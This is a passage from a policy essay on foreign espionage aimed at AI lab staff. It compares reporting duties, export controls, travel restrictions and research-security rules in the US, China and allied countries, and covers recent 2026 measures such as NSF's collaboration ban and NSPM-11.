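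The Justice Department announced the China Initiative as a campaign against espionage but used it largely to prosecute academics for omissions on forms. Colleagues who watched an arrest on television couldn't easily tell that working with China was legal and that the offence was failing to disclose it. Prosecutors in two cases tried to bar any mention of the initiative in court because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy, according to ASEE Prism (2022). In February 2022 the department dropped the name and said it would focus on espionage and trade secrets again.

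Concern about ethnic bias predates the initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, examined 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. This suggests that investigators were more often wrong about Asian suspects, which matters to a security team deciding which employees to question. The study doesn't prove that prosecutors were prejudiced, because it inferred ethnicity from names and, by its own account, some causes of the disparities may be benign.

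### Did researchers pull back?

By January 2022, surveys suggested that the prosecutions and the agencies' investigations had caused widespread anxiety among researchers, according to FYI. Anxiety is a real harm, but such surveys can't establish how many researchers turned down a collaboration or left the country because of enforcement. Frightened researchers are also more likely to respond. The pandemic closed borders during the same years, which would have stopped many joint projects even without the prosecutions.

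A more convincing study would match American scientists who had Chinese co-authors before 2018 with similar scientists whose co-authors worked elsewhere. If the first group's papers, grants or departures changed more after 2018, enforcement would be a plausible cause, though not the only one, because travel restrictions and the wider dispute between the two governments also affected work with China more than work with other countries. Comparing scientists who depend on NIH funding with scientists in the same field who don't would help separate the effects of the investigations from those of politics.

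The causes of some decisions that universities made in 2026 are easier to establish. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal funding. By October they had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). In 2025 Virginia Tech had stopped admitting students to a joint degree with Xidian University but planned to let enrolled students finish by 2029. It now plans to close the programme after the current academic year.

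Some of the terminations were precautionary and involved institutions that weren't on the Pentagon's list. Neither of the news reports that The Vanguard USA draws on gives the number. A Pentagon official praised seven universities for going beyond "minimum compliance", which gives other universities a reason to cut lawful ties too.

The number of terminated partnerships doesn't show how much research was lost. When auditors flagged Virginia Tech's joint papers with Shandong University, Virginia Tech replied that active collaboration had ended in 2019 and that the papers came from earlier work. Formally ending an inactive collaboration like that has little effect, whereas closing a degree programme disrupts its students.

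### Bans without definitions

In July 2026, NSF announced a plan that goes further than disclosure. Its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would bar NSF funding for work with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers with an NSF award couldn't hold a post at such an organisation or take money from it. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF had until then decided case by case. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called the plan "commendable and commonsense". If Daniel's university in Hangzhou were on one of the lists, he would have to resign from it even if he had disclosed everything.

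NSF's notice doesn't define collaboration. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data might all count. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that co-authorship may be affected and that NSF seems to favour a broad reading. A university that recklessly signs a false certification can face penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. University lawyers therefore have good reason to discourage joint papers that NSF might allow.

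NSF planned to start the ban in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with new grant guidance. In November it withdrew a plan to align its grantmaking with a proposed rewrite of federal grant rules (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). Congress has blocked the rewrite until at least 11 December (Legal 500, 2026, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*). It isn't clear whether NSF's withdrawal of its plan also delays the ban. A House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would impose a similar ban on all federally funded research.

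University officials and others told GAO that shared disclosure forms and other federal guidance had made the requirements less burdensome and more transparent. NIH publishes the table it uses to judge foreign ties, so a professor can check it before accepting a post abroad. Under that table, only active participation in a malign programme disqualifies a researcher automatically. Professors couldn't check NSF's criteria in the same way, because NSF told GAO that it was handling risky but properly disclosed ties ad hoc. NASA also had no written process, and in April 2025 it dissolved the office that was supposed to write one.

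Agencies that rely on tips would still enforce clearly worded rules unevenly. When NIH looks closely only at people someone has accused, the choice of suspects depends on whom colleagues, universities and the FBI distrust. According to AAU's summary of the defence funding laws, Congress has told the Pentagon to examine research awards periodically, notify researchers it suspects of knowingly working with listed institutions, and let them appeal.

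Random checks would be fairer still, and they would let NIH estimate how many of its researchers conceal foreign ties, which it cannot do now. If it verified 500 disclosures chosen by lottery and found ten hidden contracts, it could estimate that between 1% and 4% of its researchers were concealing such ties. Repeating the checks a few years later would show whether disclosure had improved. An AI lab that requires staff to declare outside work could do the same with a much smaller sample, and employees would not have to wonder whether they had been checked because of their surnames.

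## What binding rules do other countries use?

Britain, Australia, Canada, Taiwan and South Korea mostly let private-sector researchers decide whether to report a strange message. Their binding rules apply later, when a researcher accepts an offered job, travels abroad or discloses secrets. China also regulates the earlier steps. Its law requires every citizen to report espionage, and according to press reports, some AI staff at private companies need official permission to go abroad.

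| What the rule controls | Duty | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | China: report espionage | Every citizen and organisation | None for silence alone; up to 10 days' detention for refusing to give investigators evidence of a known spy crime |
| Journey | China: get approval to go abroad (press reports) | AI staff whom officials select, and some of their families | Not published |
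| Journey | Taiwan: get approval to visit mainland China | People on government-funded work in listed technologies, and for three years afterwards | Fine of NT$2–10 million |
| Job | Australia: get a permit to work for a foreign military or government | Mainly former defence personnel | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Foreign ties | UK: register activities that certain states direct | Anyone acting in the UK for those states | Up to 5 years in prison |
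| Foreign ties | Canada: have no current link to a listed institution | Researchers seeking federal grants in sensitive fields | No grant |
| Disclosure | UK: don't pass trade secrets to a foreign power | Everyone | Up to 14 years in prison |
| Disclosure | Taiwan: don't pass key technologies to foreign or hostile forces | Everyone | 5–12 years in prison and a fine |
| Disclosure | South Korea: don't leak core technologies abroad | Everyone | At least 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |

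### Handing over a secret

Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without permission. People can be guilty if they ought to have known that they were helping one. An engineer who describes her employer's unpublished methods to a consultancy with an unnamed client therefore takes a legal risk, even if she never asks who the client is. Security training probably increases that risk, because it's harder to claim ignorance of cover companies after a briefing about them.

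The act doesn't require her to report the consultancy's first message. Helping a foreign intelligence service is also a crime under the act. In 2025 a jury convicted Howard Phillips of this offence for trying to help two undercover officers he believed were Russian agents, and he received a seven-year prison sentence.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". The government's first list of these, in December 2023, had 22 entries, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people over secrets from the chipmaker TSMC. The prosecutors said a former TSMC engineer had asked ex-colleagues for confidential data after moving to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. TSMC said its own monitoring had detected the activity. The ex-colleagues knew the man and knew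 his employer was from a friendly country, so advice about strangers from China would have been little use to them.

South Korea protects "national core technologies" in a similar way. In July 2025 it raised the fines and changed what prosecutors must prove. They now need to show only that a defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that the defendant intended this. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. Such convictions may deter theft, but they provide little information about offers that go unreported.

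### Taking the job

Since May 2024, many former members of Australia's armed forces and defence department have needed a permit to work for a foreign military or government. Other citizens and permanent residents need one to give a foreign military or government certain military training. Close allies such as the United States and Britain are exempt. Parliament passed the law after reports that former Western pilots had trained Chinese forces. An AI engineer with no defence background would not normally need a permit to join a private company in Shenzhen.

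An official can assess a named employer and a described job more easily than an engineer can judge a friendly message. But the permit depends on the applicant knowing who the employer really is, and a cover company would hide that. There is little public evidence of how often Australia refuses permits or prosecutes people who work without one.

A South Korean law on strategic industries lets a company sign a contract with a key specialist that limits moves to foreign competitors. The company can also ask the government for the specialist's travel records if it fears a leak. California generally treats agreements not to join a competitor as void, so an AI lab in San Francisco couldn't use this kind of contract.

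Taiwan also pursues the recruiters. Chinese companies need permission to operate there, and some have hidden behind firms that appear to be Taiwanese or from a third country. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including the chipmaker SMIC, for illegally poaching engineers. This approach puts the legal risk on the company that hides its identity, and an engineer who answers an advertisement in good faith doesn't have to work out who placed it.

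### Declaring a foreign tie

Britain opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign power to influence British politics must register. A stricter tier covers almost any activity in Britain directed by certain states, initially Russia and Iran but not China. If a Russian ministry hired a data scientist in Manchester to write a report, she would have to register under the stricter tier. She would not have to register if she ignored the ministry's message.

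Covert go-betweens have good reason to stay off the register, so the number of entries is a poor measure of spying. The scheme may be more useful to prosecutors, who can charge someone for hiding an arrangement without proving that any secret was passed on. The burden falls mostly on people doing lawful work, who must fill in forms and are made to look like agents of a hostile state.

Canada's rule resembles the US grant conditions but is easier to check than NSF's planned ban on undefined "collaborations". Since May 2024, the federal funding agencies have refused grants for research that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the project is currently affiliated with a listed institution or receives support from one. The first list of institutions had more than 100 entries, in China, Russia and Iran. Researchers can look up both lists before applying and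 can end an affiliation to become eligible.

Australia's main guidance for universities imposes no equivalent duty. A taskforce of universities and government agencies published guidelines against foreign interference in 2019 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines advise universities to train staff, check foreign partners and ask people in higher-risk posts to declare their foreign affiliations. Ignoring this advice is not illegal, but a university can make the declarations compulsory for its own employees. Each university can judge which posts are risky, so a researcher may face different questions at two universities in the same city.

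### Briefings before travel and interviews afterwards

Taiwan's travel rule covers only visits to mainland China by people whose work on key technologies receives enough government funding to qualify. It still applies for three years after they leave that work. China's published rules cover far more people and apply before, during and after a trip.

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires any citizen or organisation that discovers espionage to report it promptly. Espionage includes illegally providing foreigners with data "related to national security or interests", which could cover a great deal of AI research. The security ministry can also refuse entry to foreigners who it thinks may endanger national security, so a Chinese researcher who reports an innocent foreign colleague out of caution could cause that colleague to be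 refused entry.

The law also promises rewards and confidentiality to people who report. Someone whom a foreign spy agency coerced or tricked into joining it abroad may escape punishment by confessing promptly and showing repentance. According to the National People's Congress, a person who has returned to China can confess through an employer. A similar promise of leniency might reassure an American engineer who has already told a consultant too much, though in China the person confessing has to trust the security service to honor it.

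Employers have more detailed duties under rules that the Ministry of State Security issued in April 2021. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021) gives the rules in English. All organisations must train their staff and report suspicious circumstances. State security agencies draw up a list of "key units", based on factors such as industry, secrecy and foreign ties, and notify each one in writing. A key unit must brief staff before they go abroad and interview them when they return. Its staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners must report national security matters to the unit.

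The rules don't name the key units, so outsiders can't tell which private AI companies are on the list. A separate provision for universities and research institutes has state security agencies strengthen briefings and interviews for students and researchers who go abroad.

A state-owned company in Beijing had already tightened its travel procedures in 2019. An employee there told Global Times (*China adopts new anti-espionage regulation*, 2021) that staff visiting countries such as the Five Eyes members had to report their itineraries and meetings with foreigners, and needed approval from their manager and then from headquarters. Those in sensitive work left their usual phones and laptops at home and took new ones. Global Times is a state newspaper and the employee was anonymous, but the account closely matches the published rules.

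If an employer reports a suspicious incident late and the delay causes harm, officials can order it to correct its procedures. Inspectors check the changes within 15 working days of receiving the employer's report on them. If the employer doesn't comply, officials can summon its managers and recommend that the people responsible be disciplined.

These interviews resemble the debriefings at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but there is no comparable public count of incidents for China, so it's impossible to tell whether the interviews uncover real approaches or mostly collect the names of foreign academics.

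### When a citizen can't leave

China's State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Xinhua announced the order on 31 July in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

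Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Exit bans for technology violations have no set length, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026), while some other bans in the order last from six months to three years.

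Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the order allows an exit ban only if a person has committed a violation, and that officials can't impose one solely because of someone's job or employer. The order's wording supports this reading, but press summaries have sometimes made it sound broader. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* describes the order as allowing bans on people who merely possess sensitive technological knowledge. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, also reads the relevant article of the order more broadly, as a legal basis for bans wherever national security might be at risk.

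The disagreement over Order 841 matters less for AI researchers than it seems, because the older counterespionage law already lets the security ministry stop any citizen from leaving the country if it thinks they may harm national security once abroad. The ministry can do this even if the person has broken no rule and falls outside the narrow reading of the order.

China's immigration agency says the new rules won't restrict normal activities (Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders won't know how China uses the powers until there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

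The order could affect more AI staff if China expands its list of controlled technologies. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. One threshold applies to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on data the state considers important. Open-source technology and published research would be exempt. Public consultation was due to close on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*.

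Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a spoken exchange could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If it could, an employee who answers a stranger's technical question at a foreign conference might be barred from later trips, whether or not the stranger was a spy.

### What the press reports about AI researchers

No published Chinese rule sets out a travel approval system for AI staff at private companies. The evidence for such a system comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

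The earliest reports date from 2025, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people familiar with the company who said its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Staff also began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs might leak technical information or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates this advice to March 2025.

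In 2026 the advice reportedly became a requirement for some people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, says that Chinese officials told selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer. Some engineers had previously needed only to report their travel plans. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment.

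The same article mentions a separate case, reported by the Financial Times, in which authorities barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China. The authorities were investigating Meta's purchase of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore. The ban was part of an investigation into a business deal, so it isn't evidence of how officials treat an engineer who wants to attend a conference.

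The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already notified several people.

The reports are fairly strong evidence that China restricts some AI researchers' travel, because three news organisations reached similar conclusions from their own sources. The evidence about how many people are affected is much weaker, because later articles largely repeat Bloomberg and nobody has published a figure. Order 841 doesn't help establish the number either. Song and Guan say it creates no general system of exit approval, and Bloomberg describes it as separate from the travel restrictions.

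Suppose Lin trains models at a private company in Hangzhou and a professor invites her to speak in Singapore. If officials have put her on their list, she needs their approval to go. If her company is a key unit, it briefs her before the trip and interviews her afterwards. She can safely talk about published papers. But if the professor asks over dinner why her team's latest model trains so quickly, and she explains an unpublished method covered by the export rules, the commerce ministry could stop her next trip. The professor may only have been making conversation, and the interview may discourage Lin from attending foreign seminars.

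Bloomberg suggests that the curbs could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and could push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. This is plausible, because engineers who expect to become important enough for the list have a reason to leave before they are on it. No departure figures are available to test this, and even if more engineers left after May 2026, higher salaries abroad might be the cause.

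### What an employer could do without the state

Several parts of the Chinese system need no special state power. An AI company in London could use its employment contracts to require briefings before work trips and interviews afterwards, and it could supply clean laptops for the trips. It could also require staff to declare foreign posts, as the Australian guidelines suggest, and to get approval for paid outside work. Normally, the most it could do to someone who broke these rules would be to dismiss them, and to sue if they had disclosed confidential information. Employment and privacy law would limit what it could ask, especially about holidays and friends.

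Contracts work less well for restricting travel. An employer can decline to send a researcher to a conference, but only a government can stop her at the border, make her husband ask permission for a holiday, or investigate a stranger with the powers of a security service. An employer that tried to restrict travel by holding passports would probably break the law in most democracies.

Democracies do compel smaller groups. Taiwan requires travel approval mainly for people with government funding, and Australia requires work permits mainly for people with past defence service, so most of those affected have already accepted ties to the state. The rules also set out who needs permission and the penalty for not getting it. A Taiwanese chip researcher can check the terms of her funding before she books a flight, while an AI engineer in Hangzhou may learn that she needs approval only when an official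 tells her.

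## Which of these rules already reach frontier AI developers?

Most people who work at an American AI lab have no legal duty to report a foreign approach. US reporting rules mainly apply to people with security clearances. Criminal laws against stealing trade secrets and secretly working for a foreign government apply to everyone at the lab, but they punish what a person does after the approach.

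### One message, five inboxes

Suppose a consultancy in Geneva, acting for a client it won't name, writes to five people connected with a lab in San Francisco. It offers each of them $600 for an hour-long call about how the lab trains its models.

Ruth has a Secret clearance and adapts the lab's models for a classified Pentagon network. The lab must report the message to DCSA if it looks like an attempt to elicit information from her, and she must report it herself if she suspects an intelligence service is behind it. She tells the lab's facility security officer, as she would at any defence contractor. The consultancy's questions can count as elicitation even though they concern commercial methods.

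More labs probably now employ cleared staff like Ruth. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later directive. Such an agreement doesn't extend Ruth's duties to her uncleared colleagues.

Tom has no clearance, and no federal law requires him to report the message. Yet he can copy the weights of the lab's best model, so he could do the lab far more damage than most of its cleared staff. His employment contract or the lab's security policy may require him to tell the security team, in which case the lab can discipline or dismiss him if he doesn't.

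Jun is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and does the same job as Tom. His nationality doesn't give him a duty to report approaches. Export law may limit what the lab can show him, but complying is mainly the lab's responsibility.

Carla maintains the lab's servers for a data-centre company. If her contract requires her to report a contact, she will probably report it to her employer, and the lab may never hear about it unless its agreement with the company requires the company to tell it. If she holds a clearance through the company, she reports to the company's security officer.

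Ben left the lab in the spring, and his confidentiality agreement still covers what he learned there. Such agreements don't normally require former staff to report messages from strangers. Federal law requires some former intelligence officers to report any work they do for foreign governments in the first several years after they leave. This could apply to people the labs have hired from the intelligence services, but it covers jobs and paid advice rather than emails they haven't answered.

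| Person | Must they report the message? | To whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, cleared engineer | Yes, if she suspects an intelligence service; the lab must also report elicitation | Lab's facility security officer, who reports to DCSA and, for possible espionage, the FBI | 32 CFR Part 117 and Security Executive Agent Directive 3 |
| Tom, uncleared researcher | Only if the lab requires it | Lab's security team | Employment contract or workplace policy |
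| Jun, foreign national | Only if the lab requires it | Lab's security team | Employment contract or workplace policy |
| Carla, contractor | Only if her contract requires it or she holds a clearance | Usually her own employer | Her contract, or the same federal rules as Ruth |
| Ben, former employee | Normally no | The FBI or his old employer, if he chooses | None |

All five can go to the FBI voluntarily. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected crime. Ben could therefore tell an agent which unpublished methods the consultancy asked about without his old employer suing him under trade secret law.

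### The laws that apply to all five

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets means knowingly taking or passing on a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and applies when the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of both crimes.

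If Tom takes the Geneva call and discusses only published papers, he hasn't disclosed a trade secret, even if the client is a spy. If he knowingly sells an unpublished training method to a private company in Seoul, he may be guilty of theft. If he knows the buyer is a foreign ministry, he may be guilty of economic espionage. The act also covers attempts, so he could go to prison even if the buyer is an undercover FBI agent.

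A separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. The law defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate under that government's direction or control. The maximum sentence is 10 years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person passed on any secret, so Tom could break this law by agreeing to send a foreign ministry monthly notes on which colleagues were unhappy, even if he revealed nothing about a model. The law exempts legal commercial transactions, so an ordinary contract with a foreign company doesn't make him an agent.

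The better-known Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they provide political, publicity or certain other services to foreign clients. An engineer selling technical advice would seldom have to register.

None of these laws punishes someone for staying silent about an approach, because receiving a message isn't a crime and the recipient hasn't agreed to anything. Another federal law makes it a crime to conceal a felony, but courts require an active step, such as destroying evidence. Tom can lawfully delete the consultancy's email, but he could be guilty of concealment if he wiped a colleague's messages after learning that the colleague had sold model weights. Lying to an FBI agent who asks about the approach can be a separate crime.

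A general duty to report would make it an offence to ignore a recruiter's email without reporting it. Staff ignore thousands of these emails, most of them from honest senders. But current law does little to encourage someone who has already said too much to come forward. US prosecutors can be lenient with a person who confesses, but neither espionage law guarantees leniency. China's espionage law does for some people whom foreign services trick or coerce.

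### What the lab may show a foreign colleague

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a deemed export to that person's country. The company may need a Commerce Department licence even if the release is between colleagues in the same office. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so it would not have restricted what OpenAI showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder.

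How far this rule covers frontier AI is unsettled. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the January rule and not enforce it. The department can still impose controls on a single company by letter.

On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Lifting them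 affected only those two models, so officials could impose the same controls on another lab.

A lab can also make a deemed export with a model that isn't controlled. Suppose Jun tests whether an unreleased model will help someone make a chemical weapon, and its answer contains controlled technical information. The lab may have released that information to him, even though nobody at the lab knew the information beforehand.

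Defence and semiconductor companies manage this risk with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI labs adapt these plans by logging prompts to internal models and their outputs. A record of opened files would miss information that a model generated on request.

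The article also recommends vetting staff according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a check of their names against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests would have a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, based on the government's criteria for security clearances.

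A control plan of this kind regulates what staff can see but does not require them to report contacts. A lab could add contact reporting to its training or screening, and Jun would then have to follow it as a workplace rule. The Commerce Department can also make a plan's safeguards a condition of a licence, which binds the lab to them.

The closer review could be intrusive. It draws on an arms export rule whose criteria are regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, and business ties there. Read literally, those criteria would cover Jun's weekly call to his parents in Chengdu. The Energy Department stopped requiring its laboratory staff to report that sort of contact in 2001.

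Licences add more delay, because the lab must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. Under the separate arms export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for them. Just Security suggests keeping such employees out of some weapons-related tests instead of barring them from frontier models altogether.

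A wider ban would affect much of the workforce. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Information reported that administration officials had considered barring foreign staff from frontier models before companies objected. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First has called foreign nationals at AI companies a security concern. She points out that a spy can learn a company's plans and partners without stealing a model, but an American employee could reveal them as easily as a foreign one.

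### Help for "willing" companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help them protect the most advanced AI.

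The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers simulate attacks
- help with personnel vetting
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Section 4(c) imposes duties only on the agencies. A lab can decline the offer, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* also describes the effort as voluntary. Because the list says what partnerships "may" include, the agencies could carry out the instruction without vetting anyone. Their work also depends on available funding, and a company that asks for help and gets none can't use the memorandum to sue.

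Help with vetting could be the most valuable item for a California lab. If an employer there pays another firm to investigate someone's character or reputation, state law generally requires the employer to describe the inquiry, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate. Under a partnership, the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state requirements for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

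Such an arrangement would remove the safeguard of seeing the report. If a government database confused Jun with someone else of the same name, a copy of the report would let him correct the mistake. He couldn't challenge a secret recommendation in the same way, and might not learn why he had lost access to his own project. The government could reduce this risk by having a second official review each refusal and by telling the person as much as it safely could.

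A lab in a dispute with the administration might also hesitate to involve it. The White House told agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence, so a lab could lose its classified work and still receive warnings about spies.

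### What happened by the deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The clearest public sign of help came shortly before then, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and advised American labs to look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with each other. The advisory fits the purpose of Section 4(c), which mentions distillation, but it covers only customers who query a model and doesn't address strangers writing to a lab's engineers.

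Agencies have also reorganised. The NSA planned to start setting up an AI centre in October and have it fully working in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The CIA's new office for companies that support its missions has already talked to Google, Amazon and others. These changes may help a lab find the right official, but their stated aim is to get more AI into the agencies.

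It isn't publicly clear whether any lab has a section 4(c) partnership or whether any agency has vetted a lab's staff. Both sides would have reasons to keep such an arrangement quiet, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists. The agencies could publish the number of participating companies and the kinds of help they receive without naming anyone.

Since the deadline, the administration has concentrated on other AI risks. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, first met in October. Clayton afterwards called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", but Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. On 12 November, officials discussed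 national standards under which AI companies would disclose safety incidents and share details of cyber threats, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Those standards could eventually cover approaches to staff, but the published account doesn't mention such approaches.

### State laws, federal bills and sharing between labs

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under that definition, a developer wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model if no one was hurt, or that an employee had received a suspicious dinner invitation.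 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers serious incidents involving models and doesn't require staff to report foreign approaches.

In a White House accord on 29 September 2026, six companies voluntarily agreed to monitor their models, maintain internal teams to check the controls, and accept outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The internal teams would look for dangerous behaviour by models, not for people trying to recruit staff.

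Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but hasn't passed any, so none of them yet requires anyone to report an approach. The House research security bill would matter to a lab researcher mainly if her work were federally funded. Feith wants any future federal framework for frontier AI to include counterintelligence. He suggests that the government provide classified warnings, vetting and investigators, and that labs in return meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response.

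Labs also have limited legal protection when they warn each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange details of digital threats, but CNA reported that it was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the act covers only technical threats and tricks that get someone to let an attacker past a security control. It would probably cover the malware emails that OpenAI's staff received in 2024 but probably not a polite offer of $600 for a conversation, though another lab would want to know about that just as much.

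### Does the government have enough people to help?

H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Recent presidential orders on quantum computing gave the FBI and intelligence agencies specific work protecting that field, but DiMolfetta noted that AI has no equivalent counterintelligence framework. Section 4(c) comes closest but leaves much of the detail to the agencies.

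Feith told the committee that the US government has no systematic way to notice when a young company's technology becomes valuable enough to attract spies. This gap matters more for a 20-person start-up that has just found a much cheaper way to train models than for OpenAI or Google, which intelligence services already know about.

Lyons had made a related complaint to senators in April, saying that the government treats a national security problem as a matter of corporate compliance and leaves companies largely on their own, according to Fox News' *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*. A year earlier, a report by the think tank ITIF (2025) had concluded that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were weakening the government's ability to stop Chinese theft. The reported vacancies in the FBI's counterintelligence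 squads, which the bureau disputes, also support that conclusion.

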